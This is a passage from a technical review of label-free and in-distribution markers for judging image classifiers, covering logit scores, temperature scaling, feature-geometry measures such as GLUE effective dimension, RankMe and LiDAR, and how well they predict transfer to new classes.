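Here $d$ is the number of features, and the result assumes that $\Sigma_0$ is invertible. The average is therefore 512 for every network with 512 features, including an untrained one. ATLI has the same problem. It standardises each logit on the training images, so its average over those images is always zero. Averaging over held-out ID images avoids the exact cancellation, but the result then measures the difference between the held-out and training features, which may be small. Other summaries, such as the spread, can still vary between networks.

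### Why a marker can miss what detection needs

A detector works if ID images and outliers receive different scores, so its performance depends on two distributions. A marker computed from ID scores uses only one of them. If both distributions are normal, with means $\mu_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{out}}$, the AUROC is

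$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{in}}-\mu_{\mathrm{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives three invented networks, all with standard deviations of 1.

| Network | Average ID score | Average outlier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
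| Y | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Z | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.56 |

X and Y have identical ID distributions, so every summary of their ID scores is identical, yet X is a much better detector. Z has the highest ID average and the worst AUROC. The standard deviation of the ID scores helps a little, since it appears in the formula. Increasing X's from 1 to 2 lowers its AUROC to 0.81. But the formula also needs two numbers that can only be measured on outliers.

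Such markers may still be useful despite this example. Networks trained on the same images with similar methods are not arbitrary functions, and those with higher ID scores might consistently have lower outlier scores. This pattern would be empirical, and could fail for a different network design or kind of outlier. Chou and colleagues' definition also allows a marker to use the parameters $\theta$ directly, so a marker could in principle distinguish two networks with identical ID scores, which a summary of those scores cannot do.

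### Rescaled and shifted logits

Doubling all the weights and constants in a network's last layer doubles every logit but leaves every prediction the same. The next table shows the effect of doubling on the earlier input A, which has logits of (5.0, 1.0, 0.5), and the effect of adding 3 to each logit instead.

| Score | Original logits | All logits doubled | 3 added to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
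| Confidence | 0.971 | 0.9995 | 0.971 |
| Entropy | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.149 |
| Energy score (log-sum-exp) | 5.03 | 10.0 | 8.03 |

Doubling the logits changes all three scores, while adding the same constant to every logit changes only energy. If the logits of every ID image change in the same way, the average scores change too. Average confidence and entropy therefore depend on the scale of the logits, and average energy depends on both their scale and their common level.

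The doubled network also has the same penultimate features as the original, so a linear probe trained on them would do exactly as well on new classes. The logit markers can therefore change a lot even when transfer performance doesn't change.

Ordinary training also produces differences in scale. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss. Such scaling never brings the loss to a minimum, so the final scale depends on the length of training, the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Chou and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data and varied the learning rate and weight decay. Differences in average confidence among their networks may therefore reflect these settings. They could still predict transfer if the settings also affect the features,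 but the marker would then be an indirect measure of the training settings.

Differences in scale can reverse comparisons in practice. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, compared methods by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct class. They tested ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with and without averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image. Averaging worsened the log-likelihood at the networks' original scale but improved it after the researchers adjusted each ensemble's scale.

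### Classes, label smoothing and feature width

The range of several scores depends on the number of classes. Entropy can reach 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with 1,000, while the lowest possible confidence falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Energy also depends on the number of classes, because $K$ equal logits of $c$ give a log-sum-exp of $c + \ln K$.

Label smoothing changes the target that a network learns. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With a smoothing level of $\varepsilon$, the targets become

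$$1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K} \quad \text{for the correct class}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \quad \text{for each other class}$$

For ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smoothed target probabilities are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class. A network that fits these targets perfectly has an accuracy of 100%, an average confidence of 0.91 and an entropy of 0.50. Without smoothing, a network with the same accuracy can have an average confidence close to 1 and an entropy close to 0. This matters for pretrained networks because Chou and colleagues cite label smoothing as one of the changes that improve the second version of PyTorch's ImageNet weights.

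When a model has near-perfect training accuracy, markers computed on its training images fall in a narrow range. Most confidences are close to 1, and the remaining differences are sensitive to scale. The AUROC between correct and wrong predictions also depends on very few mistakes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a training accuracy of 99.9% leaves 50 mistakes, and at 100% the AUROC is undefined.

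Distance scores also depend on the number of features, $d$. If each feature varies independently with a variance of 1, two images are typically about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, which is 32 for the 512 features of a ResNet-18 and 64 for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ would correct the difference in this simple case. But real features are correlated and have unequal variances, so there is no single correct divisor.

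Rescaling each feature vector to the same length is another common correction, but it alters the geometry that the distance is meant to measure. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a conference presentation, describes normalization as geometry tuning and reports that an adjustable rescaling works better than a fixed one.

Chou and colleagues avoid differences in the number of classes by comparing networks trained on the same dataset. They also calculate correlations within one network design at a time, which keeps the feature width constant. These choices don't remove the differences in logit scale caused by the learning rate and weight decay.

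### What the corrections remove

Each correction deals with some sources of incomparability and leaves others.

| Correction | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A common factor in all the logits | Common shifts, which still affect energy |
| Subtracting each image's mean logit | Common shifts | A common factor in all the logits |
| Dividing entropy by $\ln K$ | The dependence of maximum entropy on the number of classes | Effects of logit scale and label smoothing |
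| AUROC between correct and wrong predictions | The average level of the score | Differences in which images each network gets wrong |

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax. The usual choice of $T$ minimizes cross-entropy on labelled ID images outside the training set. If one network's logits are twice another's, its best $T$ is also twice as large, and the corrected probabilities are identical.

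To fit the temperature, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) set aside 5% of the ID data and tried 300 temperatures between 0.25 and 4 for each trained network. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half and measured performance on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the results. Both methods require labels, even for a marker that needed none before the correction.

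Temperature scaling may also remove the useful part of a marker. If it succeeds in making confidence match accuracy, the overconfidence part of average confidence disappears, and the marker becomes another estimate of ID accuracy. For entropy there is an exact version of this result. Write $p_k$ for the probabilities after scaling, $y$ for the correct class and $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for an average over the images used to fit $T$. At the best temperature, the derivative of the average loss is zero, which requires

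$$\langle z_y\rangle = \Big\langle \sum_k p_k z_k\Big\rangle$$

The loss for one image is $\mathrm{LSE}(z/T) - z_y/T$, and its entropy is $\mathrm{LSE}(z/T) - \sum_k p_k z_k/T$. Since the last terms have equal averages, so do the loss and the entropy:

$$\langle H\rangle = \langle -\ln p_y\rangle$$

On those images, average entropy after temperature scaling therefore equals the average cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of what Ashukha and colleagues call the calibrated log-likelihood. They found that the calibrated log-likelihood had a correlation with accuracy above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 before calibration. So across a broad range of models, scaled entropy probably adds little information beyond accuracy. The correlation could be much weaker among networks with nearly equal accuracy, where a new marker would be most useful.

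A single temperature can't fully undo label smoothing. Smoothing pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value. Temperature scaling can widen the gap between the correct class and the rest, but it can't restore the lost differences among the wrong classes, such as a higher logit for "dog" than for "truck" when the image shows a cat.

Dividing entropy by $\ln K$ can create differences between networks as well as remove them. Suppose two networks, one with ten classes and one with 1,000, both give 90% of the probability to one class and 10% to another. Both have an entropy of 0.325, but after division it is 0.141 for the ten-class network and 0.047 for the 1,000-class network. For energy, subtracting $\ln K$ is the more natural correction, but it doesn't correct for differences in the scale or common level of the logits. Neither correction is needed when the networks being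 compared have the same classes.

Rank-based measures ignore the level of a score, but not all of them are immune to temperature. Doubling the logits never changes the order of images by maximum logit. It can change their order by softmax confidence, as these inputs to a three-class network show:

| Logits | Confidence | Confidence after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.0, 0.0) | 0.787 | 0.965 |
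| (3.0, 1.5, −3.0) | 0.816 | 0.953 |

The order reverses because the second input has one other class with a logit close to the highest, and this matters more as the logits grow. The ultrasound study therefore reports a rank-based measure of its networks' mistakes both before and after temperature scaling.

A deeper problem with the AUROC between correct and wrong predictions is that the two groups contain different images for different networks. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly. Four of the correct predictions have confidences above 0.75 and four have confidences between 0.4 and 0.75, while the two mistakes have confidences of 0.4 and 0.75. The AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. A second network gives the same results, except that it correctly classifies the image that the first got wrong with a confidence of 0.4, and its confidence on that image is 0.8. Its accuracy is 90%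 instead of 80%, but its AUROC is only 5/9, or 0.56, because its one remaining mistake is the one that is harder to detect.

Ashukha and colleagues conclude that these AUROCs are not comparable across models. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) makes a similar criticism of an earlier comparison, which tested different detectors on networks with different error rates. The objection doesn't apply to the AUROC for detecting outliers, because every network is tested on the same ID images and outliers. It also doesn't rule out a correlation between the within-ID AUROC and performance on OOD data, but any such correlation could come from the score's ability to rank mistakes or simply from how many and which mistakes each network makes.

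Ashukha and colleagues prefer a curve that shows accuracy after rejecting a given number of the images the model is least confident about. Rejecting by number instead of by confidence threshold makes the curve less sensitive to temperature. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy, so the area under it still depends on that accuracy.

### When a gap between two models counts

A marker calculated from a sample of images has a standard error. For an average score, the standard error is the standard deviation of the score divided by the square root of the number of images. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.001 with 10,000 images and 0.014 with 50. When two networks are tested on the same images, the same ones tend to be difficult for both, so subtracting their scores image by image and calculating the standard error of the differences usually gives a more precise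 comparison.

The AUROC between correct and wrong predictions is less precise because mistakes are rare. If $A$ is the AUROC and $m$ is the size of the smaller group, the standard error is at most about $\sqrt{A(1-A)/m}$. A network with 95% accuracy makes 500 mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test set, so at an AUROC of 0.93 this limit is 0.011. With 50 mistakes, it is 0.036, which is large enough to hide many differences between good networks.

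Chou and colleagues predict that one set of pretrained weights will transfer better than another only if two geometric markers, effective dimension and effective utility, are both higher by more than the sum of the two standard errors. Under this rule, they made no prediction for five of 20 network designs. To estimate the markers, they drew two classes with 50 feature vectors each, and repeated the draw 100 times.

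For a single marker, the rule is fairly lenient. If both sets of weights have a standard error of $s$ and the estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of $1.41s$. The required gap of $2s$ is then only 1.41 standard errors of the difference, which would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Requiring both markers to agree lowers this to about 1% if their errors are independent. The true figure is probably higher, because both markers come from the same feature vectors.

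The repeated draws also leave out some sources of error. For these markers, Chou and colleagues used ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class. Unless they sampled with replacement, each draw contained all the images of its two classes, so the repeats measured variation between pairs of classes, not between photographs. If the standard error is the spread of the results divided by the square root of the number of repeats, it shrinks as repeats are added. With enough repeats, almost any difference would pass the rule, however little it mattered for transfer.

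Average confidence also varies with the random seed used in training. Suppose three training runs with the same settings but different random starting weights give average confidences of 0.972, 0.975 and 0.981. Their standard deviation is about 0.005, several times the image-sampling error of 0.001. A researcher who claims that a training method raises average confidence must account for this variation, but someone choosing between two downloadable sets of weights can ignore it because they will use those exact weights.

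Seeds also affect how much evidence a correlation provides. For each network design and optimizer, Chou and colleagues planned 48 training runs, one for each combination of four learning rates, four weight decays and three seeds. If all 48 networks count as independent, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.69. If the three seeds give nearly identical results, there are effectively only 16 independent networks, and the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.80.

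Testing many markers increases the chance of finding one that works by luck. The poster shows 18 measures in 16 settings, or 288 correlations. If none of the relations were real, about 14 would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Many of the correlations pass a stricter threshold of 0.01%, so luck can't explain the overall pattern. It could explain some of the weaker results.

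## Summaries of feature geometry as markers

A network maps each ID image to a penultimate feature vector, and a feature marker is a single number that describes the size or shape of the resulting cloud of vectors. The table lists seven of the feature markers Chou and colleagues tested. In the table, $h_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of image $i$, and there are $n$ images, $d$ features and $K$ classes. $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance matrix of all the features, and $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances of one class's features along their principal directions.

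| Marker | Formula | Needs ID labels | Effect of doubling every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | $\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}(\lvert h_{ij}\rvert > 10^{-6})$ | No | Practically none |
| Off-diagonal covariance | $\frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{j<k}\lvert\Sigma_{0,jk}\rvert$ | No | Quadruples |
| Pairwise distance | $\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<l}\lVert h_i-h_l\rVert$ | No | Doubles |
| Pairwise angle | Mean of $\arccos\frac{h_i\cdot h_l}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_l\rVert}$ over all pairs | No | None |
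| Participation ratio | $\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2 / \sum_i\lambda_i^2$, averaged over classes | Yes | None |
| Numerical rank | Number of $\lambda_i \ge 0.001\,\lambda_1$, averaged over classes | Yes | None |
| NC1 | $\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$ | Yes | None |

### Sparsity, covariance, distance and angle

The name "activation sparsity" is misleading because Chou and colleagues' formula gives the fraction of features that are not zero. Higher values therefore mean fewer silent units, the opposite of what they write. For example, an image with features (0, 0, 0, 2) gets a sparsity of 0.25, although three quarters of its features are silent. The sign of a correlation with this marker depends on whether the code follows the formula or the written description.

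Doubling every feature and halving the last layer's weights leaves all the logits unchanged. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and still differ in pairwise distance and off-diagonal covariance. Rotating the features and applying a matching rotation to the last layer's weights also preserves the logits. The rotation keeps distances and angles the same but changes sparsity, and it can reduce the off-diagonal covariance to zero by aligning the axes with the principal directions. A linear probe could do equally well before and after the rotation, so sparsity and off-diagonal covariance depend partly on a choice of axes that doesn't affect transfer.

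### Participation ratio, numerical rank and NC1

The participation ratio and the numerical rank both estimate how many directions a class's features vary in, but weak directions affect them differently. With variances of (4, 1, 1), the participation ratio is 6²/18 = 2 and the numerical rank is 3. With variances of (4, 1, 0.001), the participation ratio is 5.001²/17, or about 1.47. The rank is 2, because it counts only variances above the threshold of 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. If the third variance rises to 0.005, the rank returns to 3, while the participation ratio stays at about 1.47.

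NC1 measures neural collapse by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between them. It equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the pooled within-class covariance, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class centres. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along directions where the centres clearly differ. A lower NC1 means more collapse. In the earlier two-feature example, the centres lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the within-class variances are 1 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, so NC1 is ½ × 1/9, or about 0.056. The vertical variance does not affect the result because the centres have the same height.

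The centres of CIFAR-10's ten classes can differ in at most nine independent directions. For a network with 512 features, NC1 therefore ignores variation within classes along at least 503 directions. A new task might depend on those directions, but the participation ratio and numerical rank take them into account.

### How GLUE measures separability

The markers above describe the feature cloud without asking how hard it is to classify. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, developed a method called GLUE that starts from this difficulty. They applied it mainly to recordings from brains, and the later study of markers applies it to image classifiers. It requires class labels and works as follows:

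1. Take the feature vectors of two classes, and fill in each cloud by adding every weighted average of its points. The result is the class's object manifold.
2. Project both manifolds onto a random subspace with $N'$ dimensions, and check whether a linear classifier can still separate them. Repeat this for many random subspaces.
3. Find the smallest $N'$ for which separation succeeds at least half the time. This is the critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$. If separation succeeds in 48% of projections to nine dimensions and 63% of projections to ten, the critical dimension is 10.
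4. In practice, skip the projections and estimate $N_{\text{crit}}$ from random vectors $t$. For each $t$, solve an optimization problem whose solution picks out one point in each manifold, the anchor point.
5. Average each class's anchor points to get a centre $s_0$, and write each anchor point as $s = s_0 + s_1$, where $s_1$ is its deviation from the centre.

According to *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, which used an earlier form of the theory, the anchor points determine the separating boundary. They resemble support vectors, but a support vector machine maximizes the margin in the full feature space, while GLUE averages over random subspaces.

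Three quantities describe how the anchor points line up with a random vector. For one class on its own, they are

$$a = \frac{(s\cdot t)^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2}, \qquad b = \frac{(s_1\cdot t)^2}{\lVert s_1\rVert^2}, \qquad c = \frac{(s_1\cdot t)^2}{\lVert s_0\rVert^2+\lVert s_1\rVert^2}$$

With several classes, GLUE uses matrix versions of these formulas, which account for directions that the classes share. Writing $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for an average over the random vectors, the effective dimension, radius and utility are

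$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\langle b\rangle}{K}, \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{\frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle b-c\rangle}}, \qquad \Psi_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle a\rangle}$$

The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points of a class vary. The radius is the size of that variation relative to the centres. The utility is the fraction of the total, $\langle a\rangle$, that comes from variation within classes. Since the critical dimension equals $\langle a\rangle$,

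$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{K\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

This equation follows from the three definitions, because $\langle b\rangle$ and $\langle c\rangle$ cancel when they are substituted. It splits one measure of difficulty into dimension, radius and utility. If the other two stay fixed, the classes are easier to separate when the dimension or radius is smaller, or when the utility is larger.

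The three measures depend on both the shape of each class and how the classes are arranged. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* points out that manifolds with different shapes can have the same effective measures because of their relative positions.

### Why low dimension can be a warning sign

Chou and colleagues propose low effective dimension and low utility as warning signs, because networks with these properties tended to transfer worse to new classes. The result for dimension seems odd, since a low dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. A sentence on their poster has the direction reversed, but the poster's correlations agree with the paper.

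The network design RegNetX-1.6GF has two public sets of ImageNet weights. The older weights have an effective dimension of 11.35 and a utility of 0.935, and the newer ones have 9.19 and 0.908. If both had a radius of 1, the critical dimension for two classes would be 12.1 for the older weights and 10.1 for the newer ones, so the newer weights would make ImageNet classes easier to separate. This fits their higher ImageNet accuracy, but their lower effective dimension and lower utility are both warning signs.

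Only the dimension creates this puzzle, because a lower utility is a bad sign for the old task too. It makes the training classes harder to separate if the dimension and radius stay the same. In this example, the dimension falls by 19% and the utility by only 3%, so the dimension has the larger effect.

Discarding information can help a network with its training task but make a new task harder. A network trained to distinguish cats from trucks can separate them more easily by discarding the length of a cat's fur, but fur length could have helped a probe distinguish Persian cats from Siamese cats.

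Chou and colleagues link low dimension to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an incidental cue. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow at the beach. This link is a hypothesis that the markers alone can't test, because a low dimension suggests that a network uses few features but doesn't show whether they represent the grass or the cow's shape.

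The best dimension may also depend on how many examples the new task provides. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung that predicts generalization from four geometric properties, including dimension. When examples are scarce, compressed features work best because a learner can quickly learn the most informative ones. Higher-dimensional features become better as examples accumulate, although in this theory raising the dimension can also weaken the link between the features and the things they represent. If the theory applies to linear probes on image features, a marker that favours high dimension should work better for large new datasets than for tasks with only a few images per class.

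### Random and fully collapsed networks

Higher manifold dimension does not always indicate a better model. A network with random weights has a very high manifold dimension and generalizes poorly, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge. Its features vary in many directions because training has not removed any of that variation, but the network also hasn't learned to make useful distinctions easy to find.

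The other extreme is a fully collapsed network. Not all the dimension markers reach their minimum there, because most of them don't measure size. If a class's variances shrink from (4, 1, 1) to (0.0004, 0.0001, 0.0001), its participation ratio remains 2 and its numerical rank remains 3. When the variances reach exactly zero, the participation ratio is undefined, and the rank formula counts every direction, because zero is at least 0.001 times zero. Similarly, for classes shaped like unrelated spheres, the effective dimension equals the dimension of the spheres, however small they are.

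Utility does register this kind of shrinkage. Rearranging the GLUE equation gives

$$\Psi_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K\,D_{\text{eff}}}{N_{\text{crit}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers utility about a hundredfold if the dimension and critical dimension stay the same. Using utility alongside dimension therefore makes sense, because dimension captures the loss of directions and utility captures the loss of size. NC1 also falls a hundredfold when every class shrinks to a tenth of its width and its centre stays fixed.

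Features that collapse on the training classes may not collapse on new ones, and an unfamiliar image may still land somewhere new in the feature space. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Galanti, György and Hutter that collapse can carry over to new classes if the network was trained on enough classes with many samples. Each new class would then form its own cluster, so strong collapse would be compatible with good transfer.

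Since both extremes can transfer badly, transfer can't consistently rise or fall with dimension across all networks. Chou and colleagues limit their claim to networks with comparable ID accuracy, which have all learned useful features. Among these networks, they interpret a higher dimension as richer variation and a lower one as overspecialization. They use "comparable" fairly loosely, since test accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 88% to 95% in their experiments, and the weakest networks made more than twice as many mistakes as the best. The two public sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-152 differ in accuracy by 4 percentage points.

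A fair comparison requires the same ID dataset and network design, as with score-based markers, and also the same number of images per class. With 50 images, a class's features can vary in at most 49 directions around their mean, so its numerical rank can't exceed 49 even if the network has 2,048 features.

### Markers for self-supervised networks

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images, often by producing similar features for altered copies of the same image. Markers that use class labels can't be computed without them, so researchers have developed label-free alternatives. Most measure how evenly the features spread over the available directions, because self-supervised training sometimes fails by squeezing the features into only a few directions.

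Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, turn the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the feature matrix into proportions and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

For centred features, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Variances of (4, 1, 1) give a RankMe of 2.83 and a participation ratio of 2, while variances of (4, 1, 0.001) give 1.99 and 1.47. RankMe gives more weight to weak directions than the participation ratio does. Rescaling every feature by the same factor doesn't change RankMe.

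The theoretical argument for RankMe is that a linear probe can't create new directions. If the features span only 20 directions, the probe's outputs for 100 classes span at most 21, with the extra one coming from the added constants. This limits how well the outputs can fit the labels. More directions raise the best possible training accuracy until their number exceeds the number of classes. High rank is therefore necessary for a good fit but doesn't guarantee one.

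Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 11 datasets, using 110 networks trained with five self-supervised methods. Within a method, networks with a higher RankMe on ImageNet generally had better linear-probe accuracy, both on ImageNet and on other datasets. Feature ranks on ImageNet and on the other datasets correlated at above 0.99, which helps explain why a measurement on the training source can be informative about other data. On a dataset of car models, however, the best network was not the one with the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues also warn against using RankMe to compare different training methods, since rank is only one of the things that affect performance.

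The RankMe paper also used RankMe to choose training settings and compared it with alpha-ReQ, an earlier marker. Alpha-ReQ assumes that the $i$-th largest variance is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and treats values of $\alpha$ near 1 as best. In nine searches, each over a single setting, RankMe's choices gave ImageNet accuracy 0.3 percentage points lower on average than choices made using labelled ImageNet images. On the other datasets, alpha-ReQ's choices were slightly better than RankMe's in five of the nine searches, but worse by more than 7 points in two. These accuracies are for embeddings, the outputs of extra layers that self-supervised methods usually discard after training.

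### LiDAR

A high rank can also come from useless variation. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *LiDAR* that even a random mapping can have a high rank, and that a simple linear transformation can give the features almost any pattern of variances. An unrestricted linear probe could undo such a transformation if it is invertible, so RankMe can change even when the information available to the probe doesn't.

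LiDAR treats each image as its own class and altered copies of the image as the members of that class. It calculates a between-image covariance $\Sigma_b$ and a within-image covariance $\Sigma_w$, then applies RankMe's entropy formula to the eigenvalues of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

LiDAR gives more weight to a direction that separates different images and stays stable across copies of the same image. It resembles an inverted NC1 with individual images in place of classes. Except for the effect of a small constant that Thilak and colleagues add to $\Sigma_w$ for numerical stability, LiDAR's eigenvalues do not change under an invertible linear transformation of the features, which answers the objection to RankMe.

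Thilak and colleagues tested LiDAR on many networks they trained on ImageNet with I-JEPA, a method that predicts the features of hidden parts of an image. They compared each marker's ranking of the networks with the ranking by ImageNet linear-probe accuracy. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. I-JEPA keeps two copies of its network, and the last two columns are for the student copy.

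| How the training settings varied | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.583 | 0.751 | 0.816 |
| All together, at random | 0.831 | 0.899 | 0.843 |

When settings varied one at a time, more than two thirds of LiDAR's advantage over plain RankMe came from using altered images, and the rest came from the covariance adjustment. When all the settings varied together, RankMe on altered images did better than LiDAR. In the first group, choosing a network by either of these measures gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for plain RankMe and 70.6% for the best network available. These results concern ImageNet accuracy, so they don't show that LiDAR predicts transfer to new classes.

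Researchers still use both markers as stand-ins for feature quality, for example in *IConE* (2026), a paper on preventing collapse in self-supervised training.

### A test on 260 public models

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested RankMe, alpha-ReQ and several other measures on 260 vision models. Each measure was calculated from the evaluation dataset, so these are not strictly ID-only markers, but the results still show how the formulas behave across models.

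They also included intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a point's position within the feature cloud, even if the cloud is curved. For each point, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest and calls the ratio $\mu_i$. With $n$ points, the estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}$$

If each point's second-nearest neighbour is 10% farther away than its nearest, the estimate is about 10.5. The estimate needs no labels and doesn't change when all the features are scaled by the same factor.

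Across all models, RankMe's rank correlation with linear-classifier accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46 on the six main datasets. Within families of similar designs, the correlation was much stronger, and it was statistically significant in 23 of 24 comparisons. However, much of this may reflect the number of features, because models with more features can have a higher RankMe and may also be more accurate for other reasons. Dividing RankMe by the number of features weakened or reversed the correlations, as these figures for CIFAR-100 show.

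| Design family | RankMe | RankMe divided by feature width | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.56 |

Among the 32 self-supervised models, RankMe was a significant predictor on only two of the six datasets. This doesn't contradict Garrido and colleagues' results, because the 32 models were trained with different methods, and Garrido and colleagues had advised against comparing such models with RankMe. They had also calculated RankMe from the embeddings, which public models rarely provide, so Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the ordinary features.

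Alpha-ReQ had little consistent relation to accuracy, and its value depends on which variances the fitted line includes. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of places, accuracy fell as $\alpha$ approached 1 from below, although it should have risen if $\alpha = 1$ were ideal.

Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent measure, and models with a lower value tended to be more accurate on all six datasets. Chou and colleagues prefer high dimension, but the two groups measured different kinds of dimension. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle describes each position, yet their participation ratio is 2. A feature cloud can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension and still extend in many directions. Arputharaj and colleagues also measured all the classes of the target dataset together and compared many network designs, while Chou and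 colleagues measured each training class separately and compared networks of the same design.

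## Do the markers predict transfer to new classes?

Some markers predict transfer to new classes well, at least among networks of the same design trained on the same images. In Chou and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, networks with a higher effective dimension and utility transferred better in every setting tested, but higher logit markers went with better transfer for some networks and worse transfer for others. The evidence from public ImageNet models is weaker, because always choosing the older weights works nearly as well as using the markers.

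### Networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues used two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. They planned 48 training runs for each design and optimizer, covering a wide range of settings. For VGG networks trained with SGD, the highest learning rate was 27 times the lowest. Even so, test accuracy stayed between 88% and 95%.

They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100. For two designs, they also trained probes on part of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to CIFAR size. The poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlation between each marker and probe accuracy in 16 settings, 14 with CIFAR-100 and two with ImageNet. Each setting covers one design and one optimizer. The table summarises the main markers, all computed on ID test images. Its medians and counts are calculated from the poster's figures.

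| Marker | Lowest $r$ | Median $r$ | Highest $r$ | Settings with positive $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | −0.56 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 12 of 16 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 | 7 of 16 |
| AUROC | −0.79 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 9 of 16 |
| Entropy | −0.75 | −0.35 | 0.85 | 5 of 16 |
| Activation sparsity | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 15 of 16 |
| Off-diagonal covariance | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 16 of 16 |
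| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 13 of 16 |
| Within-class distance | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 16 of 16 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 16 of 16 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 16 of 16 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 16 of 16 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 16 of 16 |

Effective dimension and utility are the most reliable markers, with correlations of at least 0.62 in every setting. Their correlations differ by at most 0.08 in any setting, so they aren't independent evidence. The participation ratio does about as well except in a few settings, and its correlation drops to 0.20 for EfficientNet with AdamW. The correlation for numerical rank is always positive but falls to 0.30 for VGG-19 with SGD.

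Entropy often correlates strongly with transfer to new classes, but the sign of the correlation varies. For VGG-19, the correlation is 0.85 with SGD and −0.75 with AdamW, so choosing the network with the highest entropy would tend to give good transfer among those trained with SGD and poor transfer among those trained with AdamW. The AUROC marker is weaker. Its correlation exceeds 0.5 in magnitude in only three settings, and is negative in all three.

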